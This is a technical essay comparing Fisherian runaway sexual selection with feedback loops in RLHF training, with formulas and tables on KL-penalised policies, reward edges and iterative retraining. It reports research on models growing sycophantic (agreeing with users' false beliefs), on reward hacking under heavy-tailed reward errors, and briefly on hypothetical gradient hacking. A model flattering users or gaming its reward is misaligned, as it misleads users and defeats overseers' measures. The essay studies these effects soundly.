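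A stronger preference needs variation in the ornament to spread, but variation alone is not enough. In some of the simulations, yellow males stood out in one habitat and blue males in another, and both colours survived. The stronger preference still failed to spread when animals moved freely between habitats, because it became associated with yellow in one and blue in the other, and movement broke up these associations. When migration was restricted, the associations lasted and the stronger preference quickly took over. Frame and Servedio could repeat this with ever stronger preferences, and under favourable conditions ten in a row took over before they ended the simulation.

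They warn that male ornaments often vary far more in natural populations than in their single-population model, so stronger preferences might spread somewhat faster in nature. They also fix each female's preference genetically, so their result doesn't apply to the feedback coefficient ψ, through which preferences shift with the males that females encounter. A judge who comes to like a word after reading it often would be an example of ψ, and a tiny D would not prevent that.

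Frame and Servedio also tested variants that weakened the preference, and those did not spread either. Without a cost to choosing, a sensory bias stays where it is. Fry (2022), in *A reexamination of theoretical arguments that indirect selection on mate preference*, points out that a costly bias is harder to maintain. If a taste for orange leads females to choose poor mates, selection on mate choice works against it. Selection on foraging can oppose this only until the foraging trait reaches its own optimum, where γ is zero and the term Cγ disappears. The preference can then evolve towards whatever is best for mating, unless there is a perfect genetic correlation between the two traits or a similar lack of genetic variation.

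A simulation suggests that the correlation may be far from perfect. In *A Test of the Critical Assumption of the Sensory Bias Model*, Fuller (2009) selected populations of artificial neural networks for their foraging preferences and checked whether their mating preferences changed too. The changes were small and inconsistent and did not stop the two preferences from evolving separately. Simple networks may share less machinery between tasks than a fish's visual system does, but evidently we have to measure C rather than assume it.

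Fry also disputes the common belief that genetic links between preference and ornament are too weak to matter. It comes from Kirkpatrick and Barton, who estimated that indirect selection could change a preference by at most 3.5% of a standard deviation per generation, which they considered small compared with direct selection on other traits. Fry recalculated average rates of evolution from the records they cited, and the fastest, for mammals that had recently colonised new places, was 1.5%. The 3.5% ceiling is generous, but even a hundredth of it would exceed the averages from the fossil record. The near standstill in Frame and Servedio's single population therefore reflects the lack of variation among its males and doesn't apply to every case.

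### Prum's null model

The ornithologist Richard Prum defends Darwin's view that many preferences are arbitrary and bring females no benefit. He argues that biologists should treat the Fisher process as the null model of sexual selection, which would give them a way to decide between theories when the evidence is this incomplete. Lande's equations for the process need only heritable variation in the ornament and the preference. Anyone who believes that an ornament advertises health, for example, would first have to show that the Fisher process cannot account for it.

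Critics reply that Prum draws stronger conclusions than a null model supports. Failing to reject the model does not show that it is true, especially when a study is too small to detect the alternative. They add that biologists can't yet estimate the model's parameters well enough to use it in practice. Without values for B, G and the strength of natural selection, the Fisher process is compatible with almost any ornament.

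Prum argues for starting with the process that needs the fewest extra assumptions. For language models, this gives a different null model from his, in which the preference is fixed. Choosy mating automatically creates B, but optimising a policy against a reward model does not automatically change the reward model's preference.

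## Theory of a single round: how a small reward edge shifts a policy

While the reward model and the anchor stay fixed, a simple formula gives the policy that optimisation approaches. We can use it to calculate how much a feature with a slight reward edge gains in one round. As before, β is optimisation strength, the inverse of the KL penalty coefficient λ.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

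For each prompt, developers want the policy π that maximises

(average reward under π) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The answer is to multiply the anchor's probability for each response by an exponential function of its reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the average of exp(βr) over the anchor's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To check that no other policy does better, solve this formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

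(1/β) log Z − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the second term depends on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is π = π*. Physicists call a distribution of this form a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) traces its use through control theory and reinforcement learning and finds that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

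Real training only approximates π*, and developers usually stop before reaching it. Any response with zero probability under the anchor also has zero probability under π*.

### A word in 1% of responses

Suppose that a pet word appears in 1% of the anchor's responses, adds δ = 0.1 to the reward and has no other connection with quality. For a response with the word, exp(βr) is larger by a factor of exp(βδ) than for an equally good response without it. The odds of seeing the word therefore change by the same factor:

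new odds = old odds × exp(βδ).

With β = 5, the factor is e^0.5, or about 1.65. The odds go from 1:99 to 1.65:99, and the word's frequency rises from 1% to 1.64%. The log-odds rise by βδ = 0.5 whatever the word's initial frequency, but the change in frequency depends heavily on that initial value.

| Frequency before | After, β = 5 | After, β = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.64% | 11% |
| 10% | 15.5% | 57.5% |
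| 50% | 62.2% | 92.4% |
| 90% | 93.7% | 99.1% |
| 99% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

A β of 5 is low by current standards. *PrAg-PO* (2026), which describes a method for training models on mathematics, treats a KL coefficient of 0.04 (β = 25) as a strong penalty that holds back accuracy. Meta used a coefficient of 0.01 for Llama 2, which makes β 100. If the edge were still 0.1 on Meta's rescaled rewards, the ideal policy would use the word in more than 99% of its responses. This requires a KL divergence of only about 4.6, well within the range that Bai and colleagues saw.

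So a feature that wins 52.5% of comparisons could in principle saturate in one round, without any feedback. In practice, a 0.1 advantage is much smaller than other differences in reward, and training may well end before the policy has fully adjusted to it.

### When a feature rises

Most features do have some connection with quality. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a result that covers them too. They are interested in sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is false, but their theorem applies to any bounded measure g of a response. For a word, g is 1 if the response contains it and 0 otherwise. The average of g changes by

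E_π*[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(βr)) / Z.

A feature becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward among the starting policy's responses. The reward model doesn't have to reward the feature itself. If a word is more common in clear explanations, rewarding clarity will also make that word more common.

Biologists use the same equation, the covariance form of the Price equation, which *The Price equation program* (2018) sets out. In it, the change in a population's average trait equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, as long as offspring inherit the trait unchanged. If we treat exp(βr)/Z as a response's relative fitness, one round of ideal optimisation is one generation of selection.

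For a feature that a response either has or lacks, the theorem becomes

change in frequency = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the starting frequency and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) among responses with and without the feature. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. This is why the middle row of the table moves most at β = 5. A policy that almost never endorses false beliefs gives optimisation little to amplify. In proportion to its starting frequency, though, a rare feature grows fastest.

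When optimisation is weak, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in frequency is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the feature − average reward without it).

For the pet word this gives a rise of 0.50 percentage points, against an exact figure of 0.64.

Under stronger optimisation, comparing average rewards can wrongly predict whether a behaviour becomes more or less common. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which responses that agree with the user always score 1, while responses that correct the user usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. Suppose that half of all responses agree and that 1% of the corrections score 10. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.1, and at β = 0.1 the share of responses that agree rises to 52%. At β = 1 that share falls to about 1%, because the few corrections that score 10 dominate the exponential average.

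Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy, by drawing N responses and keeping the one with the highest score. For this best-of-N method, the change in the average of g is

N × Cov_ref(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than this one. Only the ranking of responses counts, not the size of the differences between them. If the other merits of responses spread their scores in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a reward edge of 0.1 takes the pet word from 1% to about 1.06% with two samples and about 1.3% with a hundred. Unlike the formula for π*, which assumes perfect training, this one describes exactly what the method does, apart from ties.

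### From comparisons to a reward edge

The reward edge comes from the judge's comparisons of mixed pairs, in which one response has the feature and the other lacks it. The relevant quantity is the log-odds that the judge picks the response with the feature, averaged over the mixed pairs that the starting policy would produce. Shapira and colleagues prove that with unlimited data this average equals the gap in average reward, if some set of scores can reproduce the judge's choices exactly.

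Random mistakes by raters matter less than a bias they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that independent errors with an average of zero increasingly cancel out as developers combine more judgements, but a systematic shift can carry over into the reward model.

A majority preference does not guarantee a positive average edge. Suppose 95% of the responses with the word beat responses without it 55% of the time, and the other 5% use it so absurdly that they win only 1% of the time. Responses with the word then win 52.3% of these comparisons overall. But the log-odds of winning are 0.2 for the ordinary uses and −4.6 for the absurd ones, so the average edge is −0.04, because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Shapira and colleagues show that this can happen with any majority short of unanimity.

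Optimisation can still amplify the word in this example. If all the wordless responses score the same, optimisation makes the word rarer only while β is below about 0.08. Above that, the policy drops the absurd uses and favours the ordinary ones. At β = 5 the word rises from 1% to 2.6%, more than it would with a uniform edge of 0.1.

Judges may also have preferences that no single set of scores can reproduce, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four responses in which the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the fitted reward model scores agreement 0.07 lower. They prove that the reward model leans the same way as the judge if the judge's tilt is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. This condition is hard to meet when the preference is slight. If all the win probabilities lie between 10%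 and 90%, the guarantee covers a tilt of 0.1 only when the reward model's probabilities are off by less than 0.9 percentage points on average.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that judges might favour agreement over truth because they like supportive answers or share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is therefore stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, but they did not test this.

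### Tests on reward models

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often public reward models favour agreement with a false belief. They took factual questions from existing benchmarks and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer but admits being unsure. In others the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

Each prompt had 64 responses generated under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to be accurate and correct the user. Three reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters scored all 128. The correcting responses had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing responses scored higher on roughly 30–40%. That share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer, and the larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

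The instructions may have affected style as well as agreement. Supportive answers may sound more encouraging or more certain, and the researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some of the measured tilt could therefore be a preference for tone rather than agreement.

Their next experiment tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by which group of responses had the higher average score, then ran best-of-N on a different language model's natural responses. As N grew, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often where it favoured correction. The same reward model measured the tilt and selected the responses, so this match partly follows from the theorem. The test adds evidence that a tilt measured on one model's deliberately one-sided answers carries over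 to another model's ordinary ones. It checks the direction of the change but not the size that the formula predicts.

The second language model also agreed with users more often after others had trained it with PPO. This fits the theory, but the researchers did not vary the reward in that training, so they could not isolate the reward's effect.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) comes closer to such a test. The researchers trained a language model with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, and used an AI judge instructed to either emphasise or suppress a particular value. For every value, after 1,000 steps, the model showed inappropriate agreement more often when the value was emphasised than when it was suppressed. The largest gap was 6.0 percentage points, for supportiveness, and the gap for social harmony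 was 4.0 points. These are modest shifts in one model, but the researchers changed the judge's instructions and observed the effect on the policy.

### The smallest correction

If developers can detect agreement with a false belief, they can subtract a penalty c from the reward of each response that shows it. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest change that stops optimisation from increasing such agreement. Among all policies that agree no more often than the anchor, they find the one with the lowest KL divergence from the ordinary optimum π*. It results from setting

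c = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀),

or zero if this is negative. In the pet-word example, m₁/m₀ is exp(βδ), so the penalty is exactly δ. The word stays at 1%, and the policy still learns everything else that the reward favours, both among responses with the word and among those without it.

A separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that prevents an increase on average. They tested neither version, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. They acknowledge that any real detector will make mistakes, especially when a response endorses a belief only implicitly, and that optimisation may exploit those mistakes. Their theory also assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation.

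Other evidence suggests that agreement is hard to separate from useful behaviour. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested a linear change to a reward model's internal activations, intended to remove its bias towards the user's answer. The change could not reduce agreement with wrong answers without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other drawbacks. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that reward models typically rely on several correlated features, so correcting one can redirect optimisation to another. For example, a penalty on length may increase sycophancy or expressions of confidence. The covariance theorem explains this effect, because a penalty changes the reward of every response that has the penalised feature, and so changes the covariance between reward and every feature that tends to occur with it.

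### Heavy-tailed errors

So far, Z has been finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the case where it is infinite. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper treats the reward as the sum of true utility and an error, and examines how often the error is extremely large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the anchor, then Z, the average of exp(βr), is infinite for every positive β, and no best policy exists.

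The KL penalty fails because a policy can raise its average reward a lot by giving extreme responses very rarely, which adds little divergence. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the anchor. At t = 1,000, this chance is one in a billion. A policy that raises it to 1% gains at least 10 in average reward, at a KL divergence of only about 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, the policy needs a probability of only one in 100,000 for the same gain, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. By going further into the tail, a policy can reach any average reward with almost no divergence. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the policy's true utility may be no higher than the anchor's.

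With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), the same gain of 10 at t = 1,000 would require a divergence of about 10. The penalty then limits the reward a policy can gain. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit.

They looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. The scores of 16,000 responses from a chat model were close to normally distributed. Random strings of tokens gave similar results for one reward model and ambiguous results for the other. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13 and add less than 0.03 to the reward. They didn't search every sequence, so rarer and more extreme errors may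 exist. A model with limited input length has a finite number of possible scores, so it cannot have a true heavy tail, but its scores can resemble one over the range that matters. Even with a heavy tail, ordinary training might never find the policies that exploit it.

Overoptimisation can also occur when reward errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which such errors average zero at every level of utility but are large only for responses of middling utility. Selecting for very high reward then selects those responses, and true utility falls back to its average. They suspect that a similar dependence of error on utility explains why developers see overoptimisation with reward models that appear light-tailed.

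*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyzes two cases in which utility and error depend on each other. If they are jointly normal and utility varies more, selecting for reward keeps raising utility even when they are correlated. In the paper's heavy-tailed case, the largest errors tend to occur where utility is low, and selection drives utility to its minimum. Kwa and colleagues' example shows that the result for normal distributions does not extend to all light-tailed errors.

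A later paper, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which reacts more strongly to rare extremes because it raises the ratio π/π_ref to a power before averaging. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the ratio's average under the policy. In the example with tail 1/t³, it is about 11.5 at t = 1,000 and 18.4 at t = 1,000,000, so it rises instead of falling as the policy moves further into the tail. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the gain in reward for a broad class of heavy tails. They find that best-of-N is controlled too, because the reward it can reach grows only as a power of log N.

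They tested this by training a small language model on rewards made artificially heavy-tailed by raising each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. A stronger reward model, not used in training, scored the results. With a KL penalty, these scores rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the anchor. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, they generally rose and levelled off. Zhang and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained a policy to find meaningless token patterns that a reward model scores highly. However, Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than KL divergence, and the experiments weighted the two penalties equally, so some of the added stability may come from a stronger penalty.

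*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers independent support. It compares penalties in five environments, using the best of several strengths tried for each. A penalty based on chi-squared divergence, which is closely related to Rényi divergence of order 2, often prevented reward hacking better than a KL penalty did.

A slight preference for a word differs from a heavy tail because the word never adds more than 0.1 to any response's reward. A KL penalty limits how far this edge can push the policy in one round, and a Rényi penalty does not remove the edge. With an order-2 Rényi penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's probability under the anchor by how far its reward exceeds a threshold. If a response's reward exceeds the threshold by 1 without the word, it exceeds it by 1.1 with the word, so the word still raises the response's weight by 10%.

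## Theory of repeated rounds: when feedback makes growth unstable

With β = 5 and a reward edge of 0.1, one round raises the pet word from 1% to 1.64% of responses. After ten rounds, it could still be at 1.64% or be close to 100%, depending on which policy serves as the anchor and whether the edge changes.

### Ten rounds with the same edge

Suppose the edge stays at 0.1 and every round reaches its ideal policy. If developers always use the original policy as the anchor, the word ends every round at 1.64%, because the ideal policy depends only on the anchor and the reward, and neither has changed. If they use each round's policy as the next round's anchor, every round adds 0.5 to the word's log-odds. Ten rounds add 5, and the word reaches 60%, even though the edge is still 0.1.

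| Anchor and edge | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original anchor, edge stays at 0.1 | 1.64% | 1.64% | 1.64% |
| Moving anchor, edge stays at 0.1 | 1.64% | 11% | 60% |
| Moving anchor, edge grows by 20% a round | 1.64% | 29% | 99.98% |

In the second row, the log-odds rise by the same amount every round. The row can still look like a runaway because the frequency rises by less than one percentage point in the first round and by twelve in the tenth. In the third row, the increase in log-odds grows from 0.5 in the first round to 2.6 in the tenth.

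Developers have a practical reason to move the anchor. Huang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the penalty for leaving a fixed anchor came to dominate the training objective and slowed learning. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that k rounds with a moving anchor lead to the same ideal policy as one round with the original anchor and a penalty k times weaker. So ten rounds at β = 5 amount to one round at β = 50.

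Real training departs from this equivalence. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a large reward model in place of people. A one-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time with a fixed anchor and 78.1% with a moving one, and weakening the fixed penalty never closed the gap. Long training before each reset led to policies on which the reward model was more accurate. In a second experiment, on more varied instructions, moving the anchor gave no consistent advantage. They did not track any single feature, so we don't know whether a pet word would spread more slowly than the formula predicts.

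Sampling also causes a departure from the ideal step. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that training on a fixed set of samples cannot raise the probability of responses missing from it, however many passes developers make. If they draw eight responses per prompt and the word appears in 1% of responses, 92% of prompts have no response with the word. At a frequency of 10%, only 43% have none. Unless the policy generalises from the prompts where the word did appear, early rounds will fall further short of the ideal step than later ones. The word's log-odds can then grow faster from round to round even while the edge stays constant.

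*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also finds that successive anchor updates add up, and it extends a performance guarantee to rounds that end before reaching their ideal policy. The guarantee applies to a policy picked at random from all the rounds. In the example, a policy picked this way would use the word 21% of the time on average, compared with 60% for the last policy, which developers would normally release.

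Moving the anchor only part of the way slows the growth but doesn't stop it. Wolf and colleagues describe one option, which is to blend the previous round's initial and final weights and use the result as both the starting point and the anchor. If an even blend also halved the change in log-odds, the word would reach 14% after ten rounds.

### A preference that follows the feature

A simplified model, not taken from any published paper, shows what happens when the edge responds to the feature. Let z be the feature's rise above its starting level, measured in log-odds, and let b be the current preference for it, which is the reward edge. From one round to the next,

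z(next) = z + s·b − c·z, with b = b₀ + ψz.

Here s is the response, or how much one unit of preference raises the feature in a round. (In the mate-choice model, s was the slope of the line of balance.) The pull back, c, is the fraction of the existing rise that each round would undo if there were no preference. The KL penalty is one possible cause of this pull. The preference starts at b₀ and changes by ψ for every unit the feature rises.

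The feature stops changing when s(b₀ + ψz) = cz, which gives

z = s·b₀ / (c − sψ).

Each round multiplies the distance from this balance by 1 − c + sψ. If sψ is greater than c, this factor exceeds 1 and the distance grows. The condition for a runaway is therefore

ψ > c/s.

With s = 0.5, c = 0.2 and b₀ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.4.

| ψ | Feature after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Final feature | Final preference |
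|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.36 | 0.46 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 10.5 | no limit | no limit |

Feedback just below the threshold multiplies the final rise by ten. After ten rounds, though, the case with ψ = 0.36 is hard to tell from the true runaway case, which grows by only about 5% a round in the long run.

The terms correspond to those in Lande's model, as Bailey and Moore extended it:

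| Training | Mate choice |
|---|---|
| response, s | half the genetic variance of the ornament, ½G |
| pull back, c | ½G/ω², from natural selection |
| threshold, c/s | 1/ω², the slope of the line of balance |
| starting preference, b₀ | average preference when the ornament is at its best size for survival |
| feedback, ψ | B/G + ψ, genetic covariance plus social experience |

The two anchors are special cases. With the original anchor and ideal rounds, the previous policy has no direct effect on the next, so c = 1, s = β and the threshold for ψ is 1/β. The threshold falls from 0.2 at β = 5 to 0.01 at β = 100, so weaker feedback can cause a runaway when optimisation is stronger. If the anchor moves fully every round, c = 0 and any positive ψ causes a runaway. The 20% growth in the first table corresponds to ψ = 0.04. The same feedback would leave the word at 1.85% with the original anchor,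 compared with 99.98% after ten rounds with the moving anchor.

A straight-line response can't hold indefinitely, because readers notice how often a word appears, not its log-odds. Suppose instead that the edge rises linearly with the word's frequency, from 0.1 when no response has the word to 2.1 when every response does. With β = 5 and the original anchor, the word then has two stable levels, 2% and 99.7%. A word near the lower level stays there unless something else, such as a change in the fine-tuning data, pushes it above about 35%, after which it climbs to 99.7% on its own. A developer who tested the loop only at low frequencies would find it stable.

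### What could make the feedback positive or negative

Human raters might grow used to a style and come to expect it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI models change the vocabulary of people who write with them, and that biased writing assistants shift their users' opinions. These changes in writing and opinion make a shift in raters' taste plausible, but they don't show that reading a word more often makes people prefer it.

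Getting used to the average may also be too weak to cause a runaway. Nakahashi (2017), in *Cultural sexual selection in monogamous human populations*, models people who learn both how to present themselves and what to look for by observing who finds a partner. The plainest style remains stable if everyone aims for something between the overall average and the average of those who succeeded. Exaggerated styles take over if choosers dislike the unsuccessful styles so much that their new ideal lies well beyond the successful average. A reward model also learns from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, so it might extrapolate beyond the average chosen response even when its judge does not.

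An AI judge built from the policy could acquire the policy's tendencies and its preference for them at the same time. The experiments with AI judges test this directly.

A lack of contrasting examples can distort the reward model even if the judge's preferences stay the same. When 99.9% of responses contain a word, only about 20 in 10,000 random pairs include one response with the word and one without it. The few responses without the word may be refusals or broken outputs that would lose anyway, and the reward model could learn to attribute their losses to the missing word. Training only on old comparisons doesn't solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that if a reward model cannot represent the judge's preferences exactly, the best fit to old responses may not be the best fit to new ones, even with unlimited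 data.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that retraining can reinforce such errors. In one experiment, a small neural network had to learn a true utility with a single narrow peak in ten dimensions. The network was retrained on a sliding window of 50 samples, all labelled with the true utility. The policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away. This drift was most likely when the network was too small to represent the peak, and larger networks could do much better. Accurate labels from an unchanging judge therefore do not guarantee that retraining will correct errors. However, the experiment does not measure ψ for any feature, and real developers retrain on far more than 50 samples.

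ψ is zero if the judge's taste is fixed and fresh labels let the reward model recover it accurately each round. It is negative if raters tire of a verbal tic. With ψ = −0.4 in the numerical example, the final rise is 0.125, half of what a fixed preference produces.

Old comparisons can help when the judge's taste is drifting, depending on how developers use them. Suppose the reward model learns the average preference in its data. If half the data always comes from the first round, the effective ψ is halved, so the case with ψ = 0.5 falls below the threshold and settles at 0.67. If developers pool all rounds equally, the first round's share keeps shrinking and the threshold stays where it was. Growth still becomes much slower, and in the long run the feature doubles only when the number of rounds increases about sixteenfold.

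### Retraining as performative prediction

The closest general theory concerns predictions that influence what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it expects to default, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains its model on the resulting data, the new model changes borrowers' behaviour again. The paper analyses when this process settles at a stable point, where the model is already the best fit to the data it produces.

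Their condition for guaranteed convergence is

ε < γ/L.

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which measures how strongly the data determine the best model. L, which Perdomo and colleagues write as β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. When the condition holds, each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εL/γ.

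The two-variable model with the original anchor fits this framework. Each round sets z to maximise bz − z²/(2β), where the second term is a simple substitute for the KL penalty. The curvature is 1/β, L is 1 for any β of at least 1, and the sensitivity is |ψ|. The condition becomes |ψ| < 1/β, which for positive feedback is the threshold already derived.

It also rules out strong negative feedback, which can cause swings. At β = 5 and ψ = −0.3, each round overshoots the balance point and lands one and a half times as far away on the other side. Perdomo and colleagues construct an example in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Judges who reward a word while it is rare and punish it once it is common could produce similar swings.

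*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one makes convergence possible for a wider class of problems. In the two-variable model, averaging over past rounds reduces swings because the overshoots partly cancel, but it can't remove a runaway in which every round pushes in the same direction.

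A stable point is not necessarily a good one. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a forecast tilts the coin it predicts. If the coin's own tilt is 0.1 and each unit of forecast tilt adds 0.3 to the outcome, retraining settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.14. The forecast with the lowest error is 0.25, because a forecast further from even odds makes the coin more predictable. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same problem for policies that change their environment, and replaces repeated retraining with a method that searches for the best policy directly.

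The theory of such policies began with *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which established conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a stable policy. The paper warns that a stable policy might not exist when general function approximators, such as neural networks, represent the policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment change slowly, as a rater's taste presumably would. Both papers' results require a regularisation penalty that is large relative to the environment's sensitivity. The first paper's convergence bound requires the penalty to exceed the sensitivity multiplied by |S|^(5/2)/(1 − γ)⁴, where |S| is the number of states and γ is now the weight on future rewards. With ten states and γ = 0.9, that factor is about three million. Such bounds show that strong enough regularisation can stabilise the loop,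 but they are far too loose for a developer to estimate a language model's threshold from them.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that developers in practice stop retraining once updates fall below a chosen size. Near the threshold for unstable growth, this rule can lead them to stop too early. With ψ = 0.36, updates fall below 0.02 after 46 rounds, when the feature has covered only about 60% of the distance to its final level.

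### Training the next model on selected outputs

Developers can also train the next model on outputs that people have selected. This moves the anchor even if people's preferences stay the same, because each model learns from what the previous one produced. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each prompt. Users enlarge their favourite, and the enlarged pictures have gone into a public dataset.

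In this model, a user picks one of K outputs with probability proportional to exp(r), and the next model fits the distribution of picked outputs exactly. As K grows, one generation approaches the ideal policy of a single round with β = 1 and the previous model as anchor. After t generations, the result is the same as one round with β = t, without anyone training a reward model or running reinforcement learning.

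With four choices and an edge of 0.1, a word goes from 1% to 1.08% in one generation and takes about 67 generations to reach 60%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that average reward keeps rising until only the highest-reward outputs remain, so a word with any positive edge will still take over eventually if the outputs are otherwise equally good.

Mixing in enough data from a fixed reference source prevents this. If the word appears in 1% of the reference data, and reference data makes up 10% of each generation's training set, the word settles at 3%. If reference data makes up only 5% of the training set, the word reaches 32%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed KL divergence of the reference, but with four choices their proof applies only when more than 75% of the data is reference data.

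The researchers tested the theory on a model that generates small pictures in ten categories. When selection favoured aeroplanes, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten generations. When selection favoured pictures that a classifier could identify confidently, whatever their category, the categories it was more confident about still crowded out others. When two thirds of the training pictures were real, the proportions stayed roughly even. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data was not enough when some users deliberately selected bad outputs.

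Wei and colleagues add changing user preferences, which move a fraction of the way towards the average features of the model's output after each generation. No part of the preference stays tied to its starting value, so users can eventually come to like whatever the model produces. Without reference data, an output that starts with a large enough share and enough support takes over, so the winner depends on the starting point. With enough reference data, every starting point leads to the same balance.

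The proof requires more than 99.7% reference data, even for users whose choices are only moderately sensitive to reward (a sharpness of 1 in the paper's formula). Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case, and in their experiment 90% was enough to keep ten picture categories nearly even for 20 rounds. Without reference data, and with users who initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95%.

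That rise is weak evidence for feedback. The users' preference for aeroplanes was already strong at the start, and it moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round. Ferbach and colleagues had found the same collapse with a fixed preference. When Wei and colleagues varied the rate of drift, the model still locked in. To isolate the feedback, they would need a starting preference too weak to cause the collapse within 20 rounds unless it grew.

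### Where the analogy with mating breaks down

The ordinary training loop has no counterpart to the covariance B that choosy mating creates, because the policy and its reward model are separate networks and raters influence them only through their choices. The nearest counterpart is a judge built from the current policy. In other cases, feedback has to come through ψ.

There is a good argument that Fisher's process cannot run away when preferences are absolute. If every female prefers tails of a certain length, sons with that length do best, and any harm from long tails pulls the favourite length back down. Some people therefore doubt that the process can run away at all, but the argument fails for open-ended preferences, which have no favourite length. Judges can also have either kind of preference. A rater who likes answers of about 300 words will stop rewarding extra length at that point,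 but a reward model that has seen only shorter answers may extrapolate and keep rewarding it.

The opposing force also differs, because choosy females can't change which tail length is best for survival, while developers can remove the force altogether by moving the anchor. Developers can also compare the reward model with an outside standard and discard it, which peahens can't do with their preferences.

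Time scales differ even more, since biological runaways have hundreds or thousands of generations, while Meta's social chat model went through fifteen versions. After fifteen rounds of the two-variable model, the feature reaches 1.08 if ψ is 0.5, which is above the threshold for instability, and 0.65 if ψ is 0.36, which is below it. Over so few rounds, the size of the starting preference and the strength of optimisation may matter more than whether the loop is formally unstable.

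Some writers on AI safety compare runaway selection to gradient hacking, a hypothetical process in which a model with its own goals deliberately influences how training changes it. In both, a slight early advantage can determine the later course, and the outcome can be poor by an outside standard. But runaway selection requires no planning. Peacocks do not try to change what peahens like, and standard training scores each response with the current reward model, so a response gets no reward for its effect on later reward models.

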